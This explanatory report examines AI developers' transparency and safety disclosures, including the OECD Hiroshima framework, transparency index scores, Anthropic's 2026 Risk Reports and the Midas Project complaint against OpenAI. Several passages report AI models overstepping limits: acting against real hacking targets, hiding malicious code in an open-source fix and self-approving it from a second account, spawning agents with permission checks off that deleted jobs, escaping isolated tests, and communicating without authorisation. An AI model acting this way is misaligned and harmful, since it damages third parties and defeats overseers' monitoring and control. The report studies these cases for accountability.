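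The review warrants some caution. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one author had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. Brookings says donations don't influence its findings, and most of the review's findings are easy to check against the public reports.

The OECD publishes submissions in full without reviewing, screening or verifying them, and each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its own answers. A company that takes part gets recognition under the "HAIP Brand", but the OECD says this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that the company follows the code. Organisations can't submit confidential information, so the OECD receives only what they are willing to publish, whereas the EU's AI Office can see an unredacted Model Report.

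Others could still carry out independent checks, and companies could mention them in their reports. Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations state which parts of a submission an outside auditor had examined, who the auditor was, when the audit took place, and what it found. This would help readers separate verified claims from the rest without requiring the OECD to audit submissions itself.

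### What changed in the new questionnaire

The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* fixes some of the problems with comparing companies' reports. In the first version, companies described how they identify risks in their own words. In the new one, they tick practices on a list that includes internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming and public benchmarks. A researcher could now count how many developers claim to use independent red-teamers without interpreting 35 differently worded answers.

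The new version also covers deployment decisions more directly. Companies must briefly describe who has authority to deploy a model, what evidence that person needs, who must sign off, and which safeguards must be in place. They must also explain how they set the thresholds at which severe risks become unreasonable, and can give examples of when their own systems might cross them. Together, these answers could show how a company is supposed to use evidence to decide whether to release a model.

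But the answers describe the company's usual procedure. For test results, the questionnaire has a box to tick if the company publishes a summary, followed by a request for links. Two developers could tick the same boxes for independent testing and board oversight even if one had found serious problems in its latest model and released it anyway. A reader would have to follow the links to find this out.

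As a disclosure format, version 2.0 is much closer to a shared core than to an integrated report. But its fixed fields describe organisations and leave out the basic facts about a release that people would need to compare models, such as the version tested or how much access the evaluators had.

Yearly reporting also limits what the scheme can reveal about current systems. The OECD's table lists the second quarter of 2026 as the reporting period for Anthropic's latest report, which came out on October 2. By then, Anthropic had put another version of its safety policy into effect and released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Bogen and colleagues suggested tying updates to events such as a large increase in capability or a major incident. They also proposed a stable core with parts that can change separately, similar to the shared core other researchers have argued for.

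### Reports for the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index supplied the 100 items in the report format proposed by Bommasani and colleagues. Its researchers give each company one point for every item on which it discloses enough. Unlike the OECD, they judge the answers and publish a score.

The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from the 2025 edition by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, shows how strict the scoring can be. The first question is about the methods a developer uses to acquire training data. The answer, taken from the system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, lists public information, information from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It scored zero, presumably because it names broad sources without explaining how OpenAI acquired the data. The Hiroshima scheme would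 have published the same answer on the website without comment.

| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | All 14 companies prepared reports | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 companies prepared reports; researchers gathered information on the others | About 41 |

The rise between 2023 and 2024 is partly a result of a change in method. Both rounds used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to fill in a report, which could include information they had never published. The request therefore probably produced some of the new disclosure. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an outside body to set the questions, but it doesn't show that the public documents had become better organised.

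The drop from 58 to about 41 is only a rough measure of declining openness, because the researchers changed the indicators for 2025 and also scored companies that hadn't prepared a report. Both changes could lower the average even if every company disclosed as much as before. The researchers still conclude that transparency has deteriorated, and the fall in participation from 14 companies to seven supports this independently of the scores.

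Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, to 95 for IBM. The other 12 companies averaged about 36 without IBM.

Companies that prepared their own reports scored above the average, but there are more obvious explanations for this than their having gathered their answers in one document. A company that prepares a report knows what it has done and can answer a question directly, whereas a researcher searching its website can only credit what is already there. Companies that expect to do well also have more reason to take part.

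Other groups also scored above average, including developers that release their models openly, companies that mainly sell to businesses, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. A company can belong to several of these groups. With only 13 companies, there is no good way to separate the effect of preparing a report from the effects of a company's business model or its general attitude to disclosure. A better test would score the same company's public documents before and after it put the same information into a single report, so that any improvement could come only from the arrangement.

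The reports for the index aren't integrated reports either. They consist of separate answers to individual questions, which makes them convenient to score. A company could earn points for disclosing its risk evaluations and its safeguards without explaining whether the evaluations influenced the safeguards.

The two schemes also record different things. IBM had the highest score in the 2025 index and belongs to the Partners' Community, a group of organisations that support the Hiroshima process, but it has no report in the OECD's table. A count of Hiroshima filings would group IBM with xAI, which shares the lowest score in the index.

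The index does not appear to have had a 2026 edition by the end of November, so the documents that companies introduced in 2026, such as Anthropic's Risk Reports, have no score yet.

### Has anyone followed Anthropic's Risk Reports?

Anthropic appears to be the only frontier developer that publishes periodic risk reports covering all its models together. Its series began only in February 2026, so competitors have had less than a year to copy it.

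Several companies publish documents with some of the same features. Microsoft's annual Responsible AI Transparency Report covers the whole company, but it describes a programme of work and doesn't rate the danger from Microsoft's models as a group. According to IT Brief Australia, the latest edition describes an alliance with 18 universities for outside red-teaming and Microsoft's work on making companies' transparency reports compatible with one another. Google DeepMind's safety reports and Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report assess severe risks, but each covers a particular model. OpenAI has written about risk and internal deployment across the company in unscheduled posts.

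Large developers may also be writing regular risk assessments that the public never sees, such as the internal-use summaries they must submit to California. A company that publicly claimed it had no capacity for periodic reporting would therefore be unconvincing, since it already has to produce part of the material. But a public report of nearly 200 pages takes much more work than a confidential summary of internal use, and it exposes every rating to criticism.

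### Why companies join or stay out

The benefits of filing a Hiroshima report seem to be partly internal. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications reports in its *Reporting Framework* that organisations told the OECD the process had helped them. Bogen and colleagues explain that staff from different departments have to agree on who is responsible for what to answer the questions, which can expose gaps and overlapping policies. A company with a mature safety programme may find this useful as a deadline for coordination, while a smaller one may discover that it has no policy on some topic.

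A company can get these benefits even if no one reads its report. But they depend on the work of preparing it, so a company that answers mostly with links probably gets fewer of them.

The other main reason to publish a report is reputation. A report can reassure customers, regulators and potential recruits, and a business choosing an AI supplier can look up how the supplier handles incidents or outside testing. Some small companies' reports mixed real content with advertising for their own compliance expertise. These companies also benefit simply from appearing in the same table as Microsoft and OpenAI.

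Companies may also want to influence future rules. Microsoft worked in the OECD-led task force that developed version 2.0, and a standard that suits its existing documents would save it work later. But helping to develop a standard doesn't commit an organisation to filing under it, and fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force for the first version had filed by the time of the Brookings review.

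Reporting takes staff time, however, which is hardest on small companies. The flexible format of the first version made this worse, because companies had to work out what to include and how to present it. In version 2.0, the OECD added an optional question asking organisations to estimate the staff time and annual expense of compliance. If enough of them answer, researchers will have better evidence on the burden of disclosure than the general complaints available now.

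Reporting does little for the reputation of a company with excellent practices if readers can't distinguish its report from a competitor's vaguer one. Clearer comparisons would help the best companies but expose the weaknesses of others, and Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may resist comparison for this reason. In earlier interviews with 11 organisations that had filed, University of Tokyo researchers heard objections to ranking or scoring the reports.

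This may help explain why the number of organisations filing Hiroshima reports grew in 2026, while the number preparing reports for the index halved between 2024 and 2025. A Hiroshima report can't receive a bad mark from the OECD, whereas a company that spends weeks on the index may get a low score and unfavourable headlines. This explanation is only a guess, because the schemes also differ in their sponsors and the companies they invite, and the OECD simplified its questionnaire in the meantime.

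Many potential readers know little about the Hiroshima reports. About half of the 110 respondents to a survey by Bogen and colleagues were familiar with the framework but not in detail. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness in the wider AI industry may well be lower. If few customers or officials look at the reports, a company loses little by not taking part.

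It is hard to tell which of these reasons mattered most to Meta or xAI, since a voluntary scheme doesn't require companies to explain why they didn't file. Amazon filed in 2025 and pledged to do so again, which suggests that a missing report doesn't necessarily mean opposition.

Filing also does not count as compliance with any other framework, according to the OECD, so a developer still has to meet its duties in California and the EU separately. Reusing material from the documents the law requires makes a voluntary report easier to write, but customers and journalists can already find much of that material in those documents.

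To strengthen the incentives, Bogen and colleagues propose that governments and large customers take good reports into account when they award contracts or funding. CAIDP, which supports the Hiroshima process, called the first reports a meaningful step towards accountability, but in June 2025 it urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments won't give people the legal clarity they need to protect their rights.

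## Does the format help outsiders hold companies to account?

The cases from 2025 and 2026 suggest that accountability depends a good deal on when a company has to report and how much of its activity the report covers. They offer much less reason to think that merging documents helps. There are only a few cases, and almost everything known about periodic risk reports comes from one company describing itself. Each case can still be judged by whether an outsider could do the following:

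- identify a commitment, in a dated text that the company can't quietly change
- see the evidence behind a claim
- see the decision and who made it
- notice an omission, because of a marked redaction, a required list or a conflict with another document
- bring about a consequence, such as a correction, a delayed release or a fine

Good documents can help with all of these, but a consequence also requires someone with influence over the company.

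### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report came out on August 14, 2026. Most news coverage led with a higher risk rating, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the most serious disclosure was about biological weapons. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with such weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped someone seeking help with a known weapon. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off logging, so no alert reached a reviewer.

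Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

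The company also corrected its previous report. In February it had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, without considering the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk at that time as low. Outsiders can compare the original claim with the correction and see the reason for the change, which is unusual for a company's assessment of itself. But the February report also covered the whole company, and Anthropic still missed a gap that had been open for nine months. Periodic reporting allowed Anthropic to admit the mistake but didn't ensure that the company looked in the right places. Disclosure was also slow, since the gap closed in April and the public learned of it in August.

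Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on the security blog rud.is, describes one set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times in late July, with internet access and without the models' normal safeguards. In ten runs, models acted against real targets. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change.

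Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts of these tests. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it had raised the rating because of the uncertainty. A reader can therefore see why the company changed the rating, but can't tell from the evidence which rating is correct.

Anthropic also described a model it called Model 2, which it used heavily for coding and generating data. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had no plans to release it and called it one of many exploratory versions it routinely trains. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests.

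Anthropic also disclosed smaller failures. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring any of these agents, so Anthropic found out from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

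### Would a system card have shown the same things?

System cards usually describe one model at its release, which makes it possible to say roughly what readers could have expected from one.

| Disclosure in August | Expected in a release-triggered system card? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Missing filters on contractor traffic | No | The fault lay in a platform and lasted through several releases |
| Corrected rating for February | Probably not | The rating covered all the company's models |
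| Higher misalignment rating | Yes, at the next release | The rating affects the case for releasing a new model |
| Model 2 | No | Anthropic had no plans to release it |
| Deleted jobs | Probably not | The incident arose from an employee's use of agents on an internal cluster |

These are judgements about what system cards normally cover, and a company could add a section on incidents. Anthropic published its card for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, the month after the filter gap closed. Anthropic describes the card in its summary as the results of pre-deployment evaluations of that model, so a reader would have had no particular reason to look there for a fault in how contractors used earlier models.

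The misalignment rating also appeared in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 18 days after the Risk Report. The periodic report made little difference to the timing here, but only because a release followed soon after. A company that published only system cards could leave an outdated rating in place for months between releases.

Model 2 is the clearest example of something readers would expect to find only in a company-wide document. The benefit comes from covering internal models and publishing on a schedule. Anthropic could have achieved it with a short, separate document on internal models, so the example provides little evidence about whether capability, risk and governance information should be in one file.

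### How critics used the report

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, had been sceptical of periodic reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he wrote that he had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. But Anthropic's arguments were weaker than he had expected, and reading them made him slightly less confident that the risk was low. He thought the misalignment rating should be at least "low" and leaned towards "medium", but acknowledged that these labels have no strict definitions.

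One of Mowshowitz's objections shows how an outsider can test a claim in the report against a separate disclosure. Anthropic's case for a low rating relies partly on the company noticing if its models repeatedly did something dangerous. But in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. It found the three incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar failure at OpenAI. Mowshowitz asked whether the company could be so sure it would notice the next one. Anthropic can reply that it monitors internal use more closely than it monitored those tests, but that monitoring also has gaps. One of its monitors checks 25 percent of potentially harmful actions by common coding agents and 0.2 percent of other internal traffic that involves tools.

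Critics also noticed that Anthropic's Risk Reports don't rate the threat of offensive hacking, even though cybersecurity incidents were the reason for the higher rating. The blog rud.is pointed out that the subject came up throughout the report but had no chapter or rating of its own. Readers could spot the omission because Anthropic's policy lists the threats it covers. The blog considered the ratings the least interesting part of the report and valued the accounts of incidents more, because they contain specific claims that someone could prove false.

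### Who checked the Risk Reports?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so by publication. METR examined the misalignment section in a lightweight review that Anthropic could have blocked.

Anthropic also published a review by an instance of Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. This isn't outside review, because the company used its own product to check its own work, but it did give readers some information they would otherwise have lacked. According to the review, senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level, and Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment when it could have published a more abstract account. Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair, but readers still can't judge the incident for themselves.

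The most detailed outside check was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who thought the chance was 1 percent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 49 percent.

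Anthropic summarised the survey by writing that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. The Opus 4.6 system card added that five participants had initially answered differently and that Anthropic had followed up with them. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the summary was inaccurate. Someone who read both public documents could have learned that five participants had initially answered differently, but not that one of them had never given a direct answer.

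METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a scientific field. This matters for accountability because a company can reach the right conclusion without showing the public why it is right.

The review also had a small consequence, in that METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. METR wrote an updated review on that assumption, but recommended that readers use the original, which assessed the report as METR had received it. The review took about two months, from March 6 to its publication on May 8. By then, Anthropic had developed a more capable model that the review didn't cover.

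This kind of outside review did not require a periodic report. METR (2025) had already reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, using both redacted and unredacted drafts. It reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report in the same way, and in March 2026 said it expected Anthropic to bring the public version into line with a revised draft. Both reports covered particular models, so METR's access to private information probably mattered more than the format.

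### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Early in 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project compared two separate documents and accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February, was the first that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached this level and was taking a precaution.

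*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Because SB 53 makes published frameworks enforceable, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its promise.

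OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company conceded that the framework was ambiguous and pointed out that the system card had clarified what it meant. Neither its tests nor the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy.

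The main disagreement is over whether the framework already contained this condition or OpenAI added it at release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and used other tests as proxies.

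These documents gave outsiders much of the information they needed to hold OpenAI to account. The framework contained the commitment, and the system card gave OpenAI's interpretation of it and its conclusion on autonomy. OpenAI also identified the body whose judgement it had relied on. Proxy tests made the evidence harder to assess. One section of the card covered only safeguards specific to the model and referred to existing measures for the rest, so a full check required reading further documents.

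The separate framework probably helped the Midas Project, because OpenAI had published the rule before it knew how this model would perform. A company that restates its rules in a new combined report at every release can reword them to suit the model, and a reader who sees only the latest report won't notice. But someone at OpenAI who had to put the rule next to the decision in a single report might have spotted the problem and fixed the wording in advance. Either format would work for outsiders if the company kept the earlier text available and marked what had changed.

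The complaint does not appear to have led to a publicly announced investigation or penalty. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project got OpenAI to explain its position publicly and admit that its wording was ambiguous, but did not get the safeguards it thought were necessary.

A similar complaint might be harder to make now. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second framework that covers its legal obligations, so a critic would first have to work out which document contains the binding promise.

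### Late and missing documents

Outsiders can't compare a release with a company's promises if the release document doesn't exist yet. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, describing the first version as experimental, but didn't publish a model card until weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. In both cases, the company itself decided whether the release was important enough to need a safety document at launch.

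SB 53 has since removed some of that discretion by requiring large developers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. A developer probably couldn't avoid this deadline by calling a public release experimental. Whether a model counts as "frontier" now depends on the computing power used to train it, which companies often keep secret, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a report is missing or was never due. The deadline also covers only short summaries, so the detailed results could still come much later.

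Separate documents can also come out at different times. Anthropic had published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by February 6, 2026, but didn't publish its report on the risk of sabotage by the model until February 10. For at least four days, readers had the test results without the fuller risk assessment. A single report would have prevented this gap, but so would publishing both documents on the same day.

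In the card's list of changes, Anthropic also recorded a correction to the wording of its commitment. The first version of the card described a promise to write such reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, but the original promise, in the Opus 4.5 card, covered only "all future frontier models". The word "frontier" affects which releases a critic can complain about. Readers could verify the correction because the earlier card remained a separate record of the promise.

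### How much of this was due to the format?

Legal duty explains much of the difference between the OpenAI case and earlier broken promises. OpenAI used a framework and a system card both before and after SB 53 took effect, but the new law made an apparent mismatch between them a possible violation, punishable by a fine. It also set a deadline that some late documents would now violate. These changes would have the same effect if companies put everything in one report.

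Outside reviewers have found some things that no disclosure format would have revealed. METR found the missing survey answer because Anthropic shared private information with it. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers, since many relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would have more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to do such an audit.

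Willingness to disclose is the hardest factor to separate from format. Anthropic chose to create its Risk Reports and decided what to admit in them. A company willing to do that may also be unusually willing to publish its mistakes, so readers can't tell from its reports what a more reluctant company would reveal in the same format. They also can't tell what Anthropic left out. If another developer adopted periodic reports under the same laws, researchers could compare its disclosures before and after the change.

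Anthropic was less forthcoming when outsiders asked the questions. On August 10, 2026, members of Congress led by Greg Casar wrote to the company about the hacking incidents it had disclosed in July. They requested the logs and asked how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Anthropic replied on August 24, ten days after publishing the Risk Report. In a follow-up letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs and had failed to answer most of the questions fully. He could identify each omission by comparing the answers with his list of questions. But an individual member of Congress can't force a company to respond, so his September 15 deadline was not legally binding.

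The same letter suggests that periodic reports are not the only source of candour. On August 26, OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own July incident. The company admitted that an internal team had noticed unauthorised communication between its models in late May, but that nobody had escalated the matter. This damaging admission appeared in a standalone incident report rather than a periodic one. Casar asked Anthropic to commit to a report of comparable depth on its three incidents, with a complete timeline and METR's findings in full.

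## Can readers find, understand and compare what is disclosed?

Most people who caught mistakes in the cases from 2025 and 2026 were specialists with time to read hundreds of pages. Readers with less time still have to find the right passage, understand it, and compare it with what other companies have published. A format may help with one of these tasks and not the others. For example, a 200-page system card can save readers from searching through other documents but still be too technical for most of them.

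### Finding information

Developers use so many different headings that a reader may not recognise the right section. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. Information about using a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52, training under 38 and licences under eight. Software grouped the similar names, so the exact counts depend on which names it treated as similar, but a reader who searches for a single heading would miss a lot.

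Some of the information is missing. More than 90 percent of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65 percent had anything on safety evaluation, and it was often superficial.

A single report can also have obscure headings, so merging documents wouldn't solve that problem. Mamirov and colleagues instead propose a core of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, including its intended use, the exact names of its main benchmarks, the broad types of training data and the known areas of risk. Developers would publish this information in JSON, a structured format that software can read, as well as in the usual PDFs and web pages. The researchers decided against a new standard to replace model cards and system cards because they expected few developers to adopt it.

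They didn't test whether people find information faster with these fields, but evidence from privacy policies is encouraging. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) cites user tests in which a standard privacy label helped people find information faster and more accurately than other formats. The label supplemented the existing policies, much as a shared core would supplement longer documents.

Mamirov and colleagues also built an automated system to score how complete a model's documentation is. For each item on a weighted checklist, the system searches public sources such as system cards, technical reports and blog posts. Three language models then label the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, a researcher could check every new release, wherever the developer had put the information.

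The scores need checking. The paper reports no comparison with human scorers, and it gives the number of checklist items as 23, although its table of weights lists 36. The most surprising result is xAI's score of about 80 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which describes its scoring method, gave xAI 14 points out of 100, though the two projects measure quite different things.

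| | Mamirov and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's score | About 80% | 14 out of 100 |
| Model in the document review | Grok 4.1 | Grok 3 |
| Who scores | Three language models, by majority vote | Two researchers, with a chance for the company to respond |
| What counts most | Safety tests and severe risks, with 45% of the weight | Resources, the model, and its use after release, with about a third each |
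| What earns full credit | Specific, useful information on a topic | A particular fact, such as the five largest sources of licensed data |

xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrate on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risks, which count for a lot on the first checklist. The Index has 34 items on the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, and xAI earned at most three of them. A company can be fairly open about its safety tests and closed about almost everything else. xAI's documents had probably improved too, since Grok 3 was its flagship in May 2025, before it published a model card for Grok 4.

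Some of the gap may still come from language models scoring disclosures too high. Anthropic also scored about 80 percent on the automated checklist, but was in a middle group that averaged 36 on the Index. Without human scores for the same checklist, there is no way to tell how much of the difference is due to the scoring.

Neither score measures how easily a reader can find anything. Wan and colleagues provide better evidence from six companies that hadn't submitted reports, including xAI and Anthropic. Researchers searched the companies' public documents by hand, and an AI agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 independently searched the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 items for each company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed on eight.

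The agent did best on the use and effects of models after release, where it found more than the researchers did on three to 14 items per company. It did worst on training data and other resources, where it found more on at most one item and less on as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because finding information about resources usually requires a close reading of a few documents, such as model cards, while the agent was better at finding facts scattered over many pages. The researchers missed much of this scattered material despite weeks of work.

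But the agent also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant. Someone who knew the subject had to review everything it found, and often needed deep expertise to decide whether a passage answered the question.

### Understanding long and short documents

Anthropic's longest system cards roughly doubled in length in a year. The May 2025 card for Claude 4 had just over 120 pages, and a separate report on safeguards added 25. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244. At two minutes a page, it would take more than eight hours to read, and the company's August Risk Report would take another six. Few journalists or customers can spend that long on one company.

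OpenAI's cards tend to be shorter than Anthropic's, but expert readers don't necessarily prefer them. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's cards "giant doorstops" but found OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 "stingy" by comparison. He thought it revealed relatively little about the model, and he wasn't confident that its tests would detect new alignment problems or dangerous capabilities.

He also criticized OpenAI for comparing GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses far more computing power than the standard version, with the standard GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.4 Pro on many tests. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the extra computing power. This problem had little to do with length, since one more column of results would have fixed it.

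Mowshowitz also found Anthropic's August Risk Report hard to get through and apologised in advance for any errors of interpretation, but he considered almost all of it meaningfully new. He is an unusually dedicated reader, so his reactions are a poor guide to what most people want. They suggest that cutting a long report could remove information that specialists use, even if the shorter version helped everyone else.

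User studies provide firmer evidence about ordinary readers, although none published so far appears to have used a frontier system card. For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues first showed ten experts in AI and ethics several kinds of model documentation. All ten said that the amount of text in a standard model card made it hard to skim, and all doubted that a non-expert analyst would understand the card or know how to act on it.

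The researchers then interviewed 20 analysts who used AI models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each analyst thought aloud while exploring a standard model card for a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half the analysts couldn't correctly explain what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for classifying text, and one mistook the name of the training dataset for the name of the model. Three of those who got it right weren't confident.

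Part of the confusion arose because the information was split between two cards, one for the model and one for the more general model it was adapted from. Two of the analysts thought both models analyzed sentiment, but only the adapted one did. A reader of frontier disclosures can make a similar mistake by attributing a test result to the wrong version of a model.

Crisan and colleagues then demonstrated their own interactive card, which put a plain summary beside tools for trying out the model. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand than the standard card. One said "the fact that it's one page is great" and that the standard card had required a lot of clicking. Four analysts complained of information overload even with the new card. Everyone saw the standard card first, and the new card also had simpler language, a different layout, warnings and charts, so the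 study can't isolate the benefit of having everything on one page.

The new card helped less with safety questions. Only four analysts thought its examples of ethically difficult cases could prompt discussion, and one asked how they were supposed to know which uses were unintended. The researchers concluded that the information on safety, ethics and unintended uses was too ambiguous to act on. This is discouraging for frontier disclosures, which are largely about safety and cover much harder subjects than the sentiment of a sentence.

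A larger experiment, reported in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), compared a full impact assessment report with a short card that presented a proposed AI system's purpose, benefits, risks and safeguards in plain terms. The 235 participants were AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who reflected the US population by age, sex and race. They used either the report or the card to write an email supporting or opposing the system. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

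This is good evidence for a short summary, but the experiment compared a short document with a long one, not one document with several. The card's design may have mattered as much as its length, since the researchers had developed it with three focus groups and improved it before the test. Writing an email about whether to adopt a system is also less demanding than checking a company's claim that its model can't help someone build a biological weapon. That check would still require the evidence in the longer document.

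According to Bogucka and colleagues, an earlier study by Bracamonte and colleagues found that non-experts considered a short model card easier to understand than longer ones, but that the short card made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. Whether companies should worry about the lost trust depends on whether the AI deserved it. A good test of a summary would measure how accurately readers understand the system, as well as how they feel about it.

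Simple labels also have limits. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels similar to energy and nutrition labels, reports that people valued their accessibility but that technical terms and unclear metrics remained obstacles. The researchers recruited participants through social media, which probably attracted people who already liked the idea. The researchers also designed and presented the labels themselves, so participants may have been reluctant to criticise the labels.

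### Comparing results

Two companies can report the same test in ways that make their results hard to compare. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how the spring 2025 documents for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reported benchmarks on chemical and biological risks. These documents were among the most detailed at the time.

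The three researchers compared each document with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write. STREAM covers why a test is relevant to a threat, how the evaluators built and scored it, how they got the model to perform well, what the model and human experts scored, and how the company interpreted the results. For each benchmark, the researchers rated the relevant criteria as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Two of them usually did this independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the ratings.

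Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one document, but each document met far fewer on any one benchmark. Google DeepMind's met at most five of the 19 that applied, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 on one benchmark and eight of 22 on another, so reporting could vary even within a single document. Companies could improve a lot just by copying one another's best practices.

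None of the documents met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question from the benchmarks, a full account of the techniques used to get the best performance from the model, or specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. For instance, Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous details removed.

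All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had outperformed the experts on three and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers of the original document could see only that the model had done better than earlier Gemini models.

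The expert scores for the virology test came from a harder version, so even this improved chart wasn't a perfect comparison. OpenAI's results show how much the version can matter. OpenAI used an easier version, with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models the version that requires them to identify every correct answer. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement that the easier version hadn't shown.

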